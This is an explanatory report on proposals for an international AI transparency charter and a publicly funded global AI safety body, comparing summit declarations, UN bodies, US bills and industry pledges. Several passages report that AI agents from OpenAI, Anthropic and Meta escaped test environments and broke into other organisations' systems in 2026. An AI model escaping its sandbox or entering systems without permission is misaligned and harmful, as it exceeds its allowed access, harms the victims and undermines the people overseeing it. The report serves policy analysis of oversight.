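# Designing a binding international AI transparency charter and a publicly funded global AI safety body

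## What has been proposed, and by whom

A binding international AI transparency charter would be an agreement between states that requires developers of the most capable AI systems to disclose what they build, what risks they find and what goes wrong. A publicly funded global AI safety body would be a government-funded international organisation that checks whether those disclosures are accurate. Heads of government, UN officials, scientists, companies and academics have proposed parts of this arrangement since 2023. No group of states has adopted a text that contains all of it, so the two names refer to several proposals that overlap and sometimes compete.

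The charter's duties would fall on frontier developers, the companies and state organisations that train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Drafters have to define where the frontier begins, usually by setting a measurable threshold in training computation, capability or company size above which the duties apply. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of the relevant information. Their safety frameworks set out which risks they measure and what they will do when those risks reach given levels, and the system card published with a new model reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Developers mostly choose what these documents include. A charter would make some of that content mandatory and would also require developers to report serious incidents, in which an AI system causes, or narrowly avoids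 causing, harm above a level set by the charter.

Proposals usually pair the charter with the body because disclosure alone leaves readers dependent on the developer's word. Suppose a developer reports that its new model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen. A ministry that receives the report probably cannot check this, because it has no access to the model without its safeguards and no biologists with practice in probing it. Outside verification takes specialist staff and computing power that few governments have, but a shared body could provide them for everyone. The body also needs the charter, since without it even excellent testers would have to ask developers for access and accept a refusal. The argument for public funding is that a body dependent on developers' fees would have a reason to please them.

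### From Bletchley to Shanghai

The current run of proposals goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration there, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Multi-nation agreement seeks cooperation on development of 'frontier' AI tech* (2023). The UK government also listed Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia among the endorsers. On disclosure, the signatories only encouraged "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, which let each developer decide what was appropriate in its context.

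The Bletchley summit's more lasting result was the AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models. During the summit, Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, started that April with £100 million, into such an institute. The United States founded its own the same month inside its standards agency. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link such institutes in a network. The UK government announced that members would share information about models and their risks and monitor safety incidents. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the participants commended work to create and expand "public and/or government-backed institutions" for AI safety research and testing.

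Governments already pay for AI testing, each funding its own. Canada put C$50 million over five years into its institute, and Australia put in A$29.9 million over four. The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to figures in AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. National institutes also change direction with their governments. The US government renamed its institute in June 2025 and added the job of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign rules, then renamed it again in October 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The network of institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain's AI Security Institute as coordinator.

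Membership of the network gives an institute no power over developers. According to press reports in April 2024, many companies had still not given the institutes their most advanced models to test before release. The European Union's AI Office, which belongs to the network, does have such power under EU law, but only within the European market. It can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover.

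Scientists asked for much more than governments had agreed to. In September 2024, researchers from China and Western countries, meeting as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), issued the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. In economics, a public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, as a lighthouse does. Protection from a catastrophic AI failure would benefit every country, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it.

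The researchers wanted an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that states adopt at least model registration, disclosure and tripwires (warning signs, fixed in advance, that trigger a response). Developers of models above set capability levels would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe, and independent auditors would examine it. States could enforce these requirements by making market access conditional on compliance. IDAIS also proposed that governments and philanthropists support a series of global funds for verification research, eventually on a scale of "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. The research would seek ways for a state to check a developer's test results and, later, another state's claims.

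This text comes closest of the early ones to combining a charter with an international body. It proposes money for research but not for the body's running costs, and the researchers could not commit any government.

All 193 UN member states backed the resolution that set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel's 40 researchers released their first assessment on 1 July 2026, and delegates met in Geneva later that month for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the Dialogue's work on safe and trustworthy AI, wrote in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) that the Panel was to build the evidence and the Dialogue was to turn it into direction for policymakers. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies.

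About 170 countries took part in Geneva. By September the link between the two UN bodies looked weaker than planned. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and the other co-lead, Costa Rica's science minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, complained that scientists and diplomats were still working on separate tracks. They asked for a formal channel from the Panel into the Dialogue before its next round in May 2027. They also want developers to publish their safety protocols, independent testers to examine new systems against agreed thresholds before release, and somebody to monitor and report incidents afterwards. They would draw a common baseline from existing texts, such as the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the commitments that companies made in Seoul. A trust fund, modelled on the one behind the UN's climate panel, would pay for poorer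 countries to take part. The recommendations do not bind any of the 170 governments.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the other founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

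Unlike the other proposals for a new institution, WAICO has a signed founding agreement. Its announced purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". That could one day include transparency, but the announced aims neither require developers to disclose anything nor give inspectors access to models.

### The Call for Control

Events in the summer of 2026 brought the question to heads of government. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for slower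 development. Much of what the public knew about the July incidents came from the companies' own announcements, which no international rule had required.

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page appeal. Its full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). After a preamble on the recent incidents and on the need for human direction, oversight and control, the signatories make three demands:

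1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should further develop and coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, with shared reporting of serious safety incidents as part of it. They should also make sure that countries in all regions can draw on scientific capacity, expertise and evaluation that they trust.
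3. UN member states should build on the international mechanisms they already have and explore creating an institution. It would be able to set standards, make verification possible and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The text contains weak forms of both the transparency charter and the safety body. The word "mandatory" appears in a request to companies, with no law behind it, and the institution is something for states to "explore". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the signatories founded no agency and set no thresholds. They also left open who would pay. Still, the third demand commits them to more than it may seem to, because an institution that convenes states when a model crosses a threshold has to learn of the crossing from the developer's report or its own tests. News' *Norway, Finland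 propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The comparison suggests that the institution would have inspectors, though the text doesn't mention any.

Twenty-two leaders signed the Call at its launch, for the European Commission and 20 countries: Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan had joined WAICO two months before, so at least one government has backed both. Guterres welcomed the Call the day it launched, as the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported, and urged member states to explore the institution. The UN Panel released a brief on the loss of human control at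 the same time.

The list had grown to 26 countries by 25 September, according to Perspektif's Turkish-language report *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026) reports that leaders from 31 countries took part in an online meeting that Støre and Stubb held on 28 October, though a government can attend without signing. Experts from interested states are now to study possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*.

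The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, had not joined the Call by the September count. Britain, home to Google DeepMind, and France, home to Mistral AI, were missing at the launch. The Call therefore began with support from many countries that would bear the risks of frontier models but few that could regulate the companies making them.

### Paris and Manchester

France and Britain have since started their own initiatives. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted about fifty participants, including heads of government, company executives and the US Treasury secretary. The meeting ended with a joint declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). As ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes it, the declaration includes much of what a charter would. Developers commit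 to telling the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, letting qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, and building in ways to shut them down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories are to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in one public repository.

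The word "non-sensitive" points to a problem any charter will face. Inspectors need some information that the public should not have, such as a test showing how a model helps with a biological weapon. The usual answer is tiered disclosure, in which the public, regulators and cleared inspectors each receive a different amount of information. The Paris signatories settled the outline of the public tier and agreed to study a dedicated international mechanism for cooperation beyond it.

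Companies signed the declaration alongside states in Paris, which sets it apart from the Call for Control. The Canadian government's list of signatories, as given in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026), has the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI are not on it. Neither is Japan, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists it among the endorsers. The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its content but that it would never work without teeth and without "people to do the follow-ups". Following up would be the job of a safety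 body.

Three days later, British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agreeing to explore how their countries' initiatives could reinforce international cooperation. The statement creates no legal obligations, but it loosely links Britain to one of the two governments behind the Call.

Britain's own plan followed on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Its four guardrails are in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

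- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn of the risks, because developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

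A transparency charter would put the second guardrail into law. A safety body would carry out the third, though Burnham has not said whether the independent experts would belong to a new international organisation, the existing institutes or private firms. For now, the British government offers its own AI Security Institute to other countries. Britain's recent Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but this national funding is largely for domestic uses.

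The timetable runs for about a year. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain then holds the G20 presidency through 2027, and the leaders' summit in Manchester is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AP reported that Burnham wants G20 members to sign the Compact at the summit. Using the G20 addresses the weakness of the Call, since the United States and China are both members. It also puts the text before President Donald Trump, who has publicly dismissed international guardrails.

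### The initiatives side by side

No initiative so far combines a binding text, disclosure duties for developers and public funding for an international body. WAICO is based on an agreement signed by states, but no duty to disclose has been announced. The Paris Call contains the fullest disclosure commitments, but it is not legally binding.

| Initiative | Binding? | Disclosure duties? | Public money? | Who has joined |
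|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | No | No; encourages transparency | None pledged in the text | 28 countries, including the United States and China |
| Network of AI safety institutes (May 2024) | No | None on developers; members share information | Yes, through national budgets | Ten countries and the EU at the founding |
| IDAIS statement (September 2024) | No | Proposed, with model registration | Proposed for research, alongside philanthropy | Individual scientists |
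| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue (first assessment and meeting July 2026) | No | None; co-leads recommend published safety protocols | Co-leads propose a trust fund for participation | 193 states behind the Panel; 170 countries at Geneva |
| WAICO (July 2026) | Yes, as an agreement between states to found an organisation | None announced | No terms in the founding announcement | 29 countries, including China and Russia |
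| Call for Control (September 2026) | No | Requested of companies; shared incident reporting between states | None pledged | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; 26 countries by 25 September; neither the United States nor China |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | No | Voluntary commitments on risks, test results and incidents | None pledged | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups on the Canadian list |
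| Manchester Compact (proposed November 2026) | Undecided; signature planned for November 2027 | Proposed | British national funds only | No signatories yet; for negotiation in the G20 |

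## Deciding whether an international instrument is needed at all

A government that wants to know what frontier developers are building has four options. It can pass a national law, leave the work to a standards body that the industry founds and pays for, rely on a network of national AI safety institutes like the one that grew out of the Seoul summit, or negotiate a binding international instrument, such as a transparency charter with a safety body. A treaty would take the longest and limit governments the most, so its supporters need to show that the easier options leave something important undone.

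### The argument for international action

The argument has three premises:

1. AI causes harms that cross borders, so no country can protect itself by regulating only the developers on its own soil.
2. Safety research is a public good, and each state spends too little on it because most of the benefit goes to others.
3. A state that regulates alone loses ground to states that don't, so each waits for the rest.

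If all three hold, governments acting separately will end up with less oversight than they would choose together.

The July 2026 incidents are the best evidence on cross-border harm. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken into its systems, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later to say that its agent was responsible, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The same agent also compromised a client of another company, Modal. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that Anthropic has since disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, so American law could in principle have dealt with that breach, but the attack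 didn't depend on their location. If the victim had been a hospital in Nairobi, the Kenyan government would have had few ways to find out whose agent was responsible.

The larger dangers are still hypothetical. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* lists a pandemic from a bioweapon made abroad with AI's help, and a cyberthreat that copies itself and adapts without limit. But people worldwide are already exposed to American models. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that more than three quarters of the billion people who use America's leading AI platforms live outside the United States. Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and is the most prominent official critic of international AI governance.

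The premise about borders holds, but it supports a treaty less firmly than it seems to, because only a few countries have frontier developers. If those few regulated their developers well, other countries would be safer even without signing a treaty. But those other countries would then depend on laws they cannot vote on or enforce.

A hypothetical example illustrates the public-good premise. Suppose a reliable test for whether a model is hiding its abilities would cost $100 million to develop and would be worth $20 million to each of 20 countries. The countries would gain $400 million in total, but none would pay for the test alone because it would get back only $20 million. More generally, a country acting alone stops adding money when the last dollar brings that country a dollar of benefit. The best level of funding for the group is higher, where the last dollar brings a dollar of benefit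 across all the countries combined. If *n* countries benefit equally, each one counts only 1/*n* of the value of the research it funds.

Public spending on AI safety looks low. The American institute gets about $10 million a year, while the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, by Kratsios's figures. That is roughly 70,000 times as much, although the companies also fund their own safety work. In their statement, published in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the IDAIS scientists wanted global research funds to grow eventually to a third of AI research and development.

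Free-riding explains only part of this. Companies have commercial reasons to do some safety research, because customers don't want agents that damage their systems. The theory also predicts that countries with the most at stake will contribute the most, yet the United States, home to so many developers, spends far less on its institute than Britain does. Political choice explains that better than free-riding does. Free-riding is a good reason for a shared research fund, but it supports disclosure duties only in that companies have little reason to volunteer test results and incident reports that help everyone, including their competitors.

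The premise about competition matches how President Trump talks about AI. He prefers the word "superintelligence", and told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that whoever wins it wins, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Many people inside the companies seem to think that no country can slow down alone. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, a California Democrat.

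How much a state loses by going first depends on the rule. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that on 30 November Dario Amodei suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A country that imposed this alone would give its rivals two or three months with each generation of models. Requiring companies to publish a safety framework or file incident reports would put it at much less of a disadvantage. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) noted that California, New York and Illinois already have frontier safety laws. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. Even a short delay may be bearable. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

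Competition is a strong reason to coordinate rules that slow AI development, but only a weak reason for a transparency charter, which would mostly make development more visible. Deep inspection is the exception, because a developer may fear that its methods will reach foreign rivals. A state that opened its companies to inspectors could fairly object if other states kept theirs closed.

Even if all three premises were certain, they would show only that states should cooperate. The case for a *binding* instrument also assumes that governments and companies abandon voluntary cooperation when it becomes burdensome, which can be tested against the record of past pledges.

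### The American objection

Kratsios told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the US administration totally rejects global governance of AI and that governance "must be local". He repeated the rejection at the UN Security Council on 23 September, after the summer's incidents, and said that no "global regulator" would secure a prosperous future. He said the United States had already acted at home by working with frontier developers on testing, setting up clearinghouses for software vulnerabilities and clarifying which existing laws cover harmful uses. Anews reported that the administration sees no reason in this record to pause development or constrain it with new global structures.

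Kratsios told the Security Council that the American people's representatives would legislate for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people. But a treaty need not bypass legislatures. The US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds vote, and national laws would then place the duties on companies. When Kratsios attacked UN plans in 2025, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, similarly replied that regulation stays in sovereign jurisdictions and that the UN only provides platforms for cooperation, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

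The argument also leaves out people in other countries. A Kenyan who uses an American model has no representative in Congress, and Congress has not yet legislated on AI even for Americans. Saxena reported that eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Kratsios's point still applies to one design, an international body that can lower thresholds or add duties by itself. Drafters can address this by letting each legislature accept or refuse such changes, though the rules would then lag further behind the technology.

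**Central control invites tyranny.** Kratsios argued in New Delhi that a focus on risk becomes an excuse for centralisation and so increases the danger of "tyrannical control". How far he is right depends on the body's powers. Anyone who wanted to dominate AI would have an obvious reason to capture a body that could license models or halt training anywhere in the world. They would gain much less from capturing one that reads reports and publishes findings. Secrecy also concentrates power, because only a small number of executives and officials now know what the unreleased models can do. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the same Security Council meeting that no single actor should dominate AI, and they asked for international cooperation.

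The US government already exercises some of the control that Kratsios warns about. One bill now in the Senate would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) observe in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The administration also held two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls until about the end of June. Any authority to approve or forbid models, whether held by a president or an international director, carries a real danger of concentrated power. That is a good reason to be much more careful about giving a safety body such authority than about giving it information.

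**Safety rules entrench incumbents.** Large companies can afford compliance departments and small ones can't. Legislators usually respond with thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It places heavier duties on developers whose AI spending over 36 months passes set levels, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). In a press release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, supporters argued that tying the bill's scope to large research budgets would let smaller innovators get on with their work.

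Thresholds spare small firms the paperwork, but they don't keep large firms from writing the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would draft them. A month later, a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it reflected the company's business interests. If Hashim is right, Anthropic used its influence to seek lighter rules, whereas Kratsios expects incumbents to gain from heavy ones. Both concerns are reasons to keep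 developers from controlling the drafting, but they don't justify doing without rules.

Kratsios said in New Delhi that a focus on speculative risks isolates developing countries from the AI economy. But a charter's duties would fall on frontier developers, hardly any of which are in poor countries, and governments there would gain test results they can't produce themselves. According to an essay from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, a handful of countries build, evaluate and govern the most influential models, while the societies that use them have little say over the standards. Evaluators also often overlook those societies' languages and local conditions.

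Kratsios says the problem is that poorer countries lack finance and technical skill. Disclosure rules neither cause nor relieve these shortages. The American offer addresses them through new programmes at the US development bank and the Export-Import Bank, a World Bank fund, and volunteers to help install AI in public services. A finance minister may well prefer that help to a seat on a safety body. The objection is strongest against the IDAIS idea of making market access conditional on compliance. A developer that found the rules too expensive might stop serving small markets, and their governments would have little leverage to bring it back.

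Kratsios also warned the New Delhi audience against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic". People who want far stricter rules share this worry. A safety body that published reassuring reports about models it couldn't properly assess might make the public more complacent. The IDAIS scientists conceded that testing gives only a coarse-grained understanding of a model and cannot guarantee its safety. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, said in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

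This objection defeats any scheme where the body awards a pass or a seal of approval. It is weaker if the body publishes what its testers tried, what they found and how much access they had, because readers can then judge how far to rely on the result. The body also has to be compared with present practice, in which the public relies mainly on what developers choose to publish about their own models.

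The administration does not reject every international text. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity to partner countries as an alternative to restrictive regulation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Helberg also described continuing talks with allies on coordinated responses to certain national security threats. Despite the talk of fear and bureaucracy, Kratsios acknowledged in New Delhi that policies to safeguard the public interest are necessary to earn the public's trust. Kratsios was speaking of Americans, but most users are foreign, and they presumably need persuading too.

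### What the alternatives would disclose, and to whom

Kratsios prefers national legislation, and three serious proposals were before Congress or in circulation by 4 December 2026. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a testing regime and the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who examines the models.

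Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents. According to a Politico story summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revision would widen the incident reporting and require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors with little human help.

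Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but a company would need approval before it released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal deployment and release. The government could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

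Covering internal deployment is important because the agent that broke into Hugging Face used an internal prototype. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI's admission, would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems that a company offers to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would therefore miss the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

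The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is timing, since most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Passage is uncertain for all the bills. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Foreign governments would gain only indirectly, because Hashim and colleagues describe no duty to share findings abroad in any of the three proposals.

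The industry's own plan is a standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, following a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Hassabis wants an organisation that tests the most powerful systems before public release, and expects most of the money to come from industry, because testing at scale takes expensive staff and computing power.

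FINRA is a private body, but federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. Without a similar law, an AI developer that disliked a test result could leave the standards body or never join. According to press reports, the Trump administration was considering a watchdog modeled on FINRA in July, so such a law is conceivable. Even then, testing before public release would miss models that a company uses only internally. The Straits Times' account mentions no duty to publish results or to show them to foreign governments.

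On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a more modest agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor also assesses them. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

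Under this arrangement, information goes up to the company's board and no further. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but none of the four layers lets one company see another's audit. The accord contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*).

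The accord still has some value for a drafter. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), its signatories accept in writing that outsiders should check their controls and that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A government that wanted disclosure could require the same auditors to send their reports to a regulator.

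A network of national institutes would need no new treaty. The Atlantic Council essay argues for a federation of institutes with common reporting standards and shared testing methods, and compares it to the internet, which works through common technical standards without a central authority. It argues that political agreement will be slow, but technical cooperation can start now. This is convincing for testing methods, since every institute gains when all of them measure the same thing in the same way.

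The internet comparison doesn't hold for information that developers would rather not share. A computer network needs the common protocol to connect to others, but a developer with an alarming test result gains nothing by reporting it in the common format. Institutes without legal powers can pass on only what companies have chosen to give them.

| Option | What developers would disclose | Who would see it | Legal force |
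|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Model information, risk plans, incidents, self-improvement work | The public, the US government and independent verifiers, depending on the item | Binding if passed |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, for approval before release | Independent verifiers and the US regulator | Binding if passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Models, before internal deployment and before release | US government evaluators inside the company | Binding if passed |
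| Industry standards body | The most powerful models, before public release | The body's testers | Voluntary unless a law requires membership |
| White House accord | Findings on internal controls | External auditors and a committee of the company's board | Voluntary |
| Network of institutes | Whatever companies agree to share or national law requires | The national institute, then other members as far as it can share | None of its own |
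| Transparency charter with a safety body | The items in the treaty text | The public, regulators and cleared inspectors, in tiers | Binding on states that join |

Only the charter would give governments outside a developer's home country a right to the information.

### The objection from supporters of a ban

Some critics would consider a charter harmful as well as weak, because it would make a dangerous race look respectable. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a summary of their plan defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that is capable enough to dominate humans. When Amodei published proposals for slower development in November, Casar answered that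 Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. On this view, nobody should build such systems, and a treaty would make developers who build them look responsible as long as they filed their reports on time. Governments that had spent years negotiating disclosure might also believe they had dealt with the problem.

Hashim argued that the leaked Anthropic draft could forestall stronger regulation and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. A charter with similar clauses could have the same effects on a larger scale.

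Amodei has responded to calls for a ban by writing that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, and that its benefits are great. This does not answer the complaint about legitimacy. A better answer is that supporters of a ban urgently need most of what a charter would provide. To enforce a ban, officials would have to test whether a particular model matches human performance, and they would need declarations and inspections to detect a company or state training such a model in secret.

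That answer works only if the charter keeps a ban possible. Its text would have to make clear that compliance does not give permission to build or release a model, and that any country may adopt stricter rules. The three American proposals treat state laws this way, as a minimum that others may exceed.

### When national action would be enough

A charter would add little if national laws achieved the same result, but that would require every country with a frontier developer to enforce a disclosure law that covers internal deployment. Few countries have a frontier developer, so this is more likely than getting separate laws in 190 countries. The EU already has compulsory powers within its own market. The United States, the most important case, has no federal law of this kind.

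The home governments would also have to share what they learned with the countries where people use the models, promptly and in a form that others could compare, even when the findings were bad for a national champion. They would have to keep their laws in force when a rival seemed to be catching up, which is hard to promise for a government that regards AI as a race. Finally, frontier development would have to stay in a few countries. If companies in twenty more countries could train such models, one country with a lax law could undo the work of the others.

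If passed, the SAFE AI Act would weaken the case for a broad charter more than any other pending measure would, because American inspectors would see the most important models before anyone used them. An international instrument could then be much narrower. It would need to give other governments access to the inspectors' findings, set a common form for incident reports, and provide some way for the United States and China to check each other's claims.

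## Making the charter binding

Supporters of a binding charter expect AI companies to stop keeping voluntary promises once doing so becomes expensive. Companies have made two large sets of promises to governments since 2023, and researchers have scored the companies on both.

### What companies did with their pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, to report publicly on capabilities and risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to check from outside. They split the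 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence of each in the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

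These scores measure what companies published. A company with excellent security gets a zero if it publishes nothing about it, even though some secrecy about security is sensible. Other scores are too generous, since eight companies that made no image or audio models still got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledges. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, people who defended the pledges valued them for being faster and more flexible than legislation.

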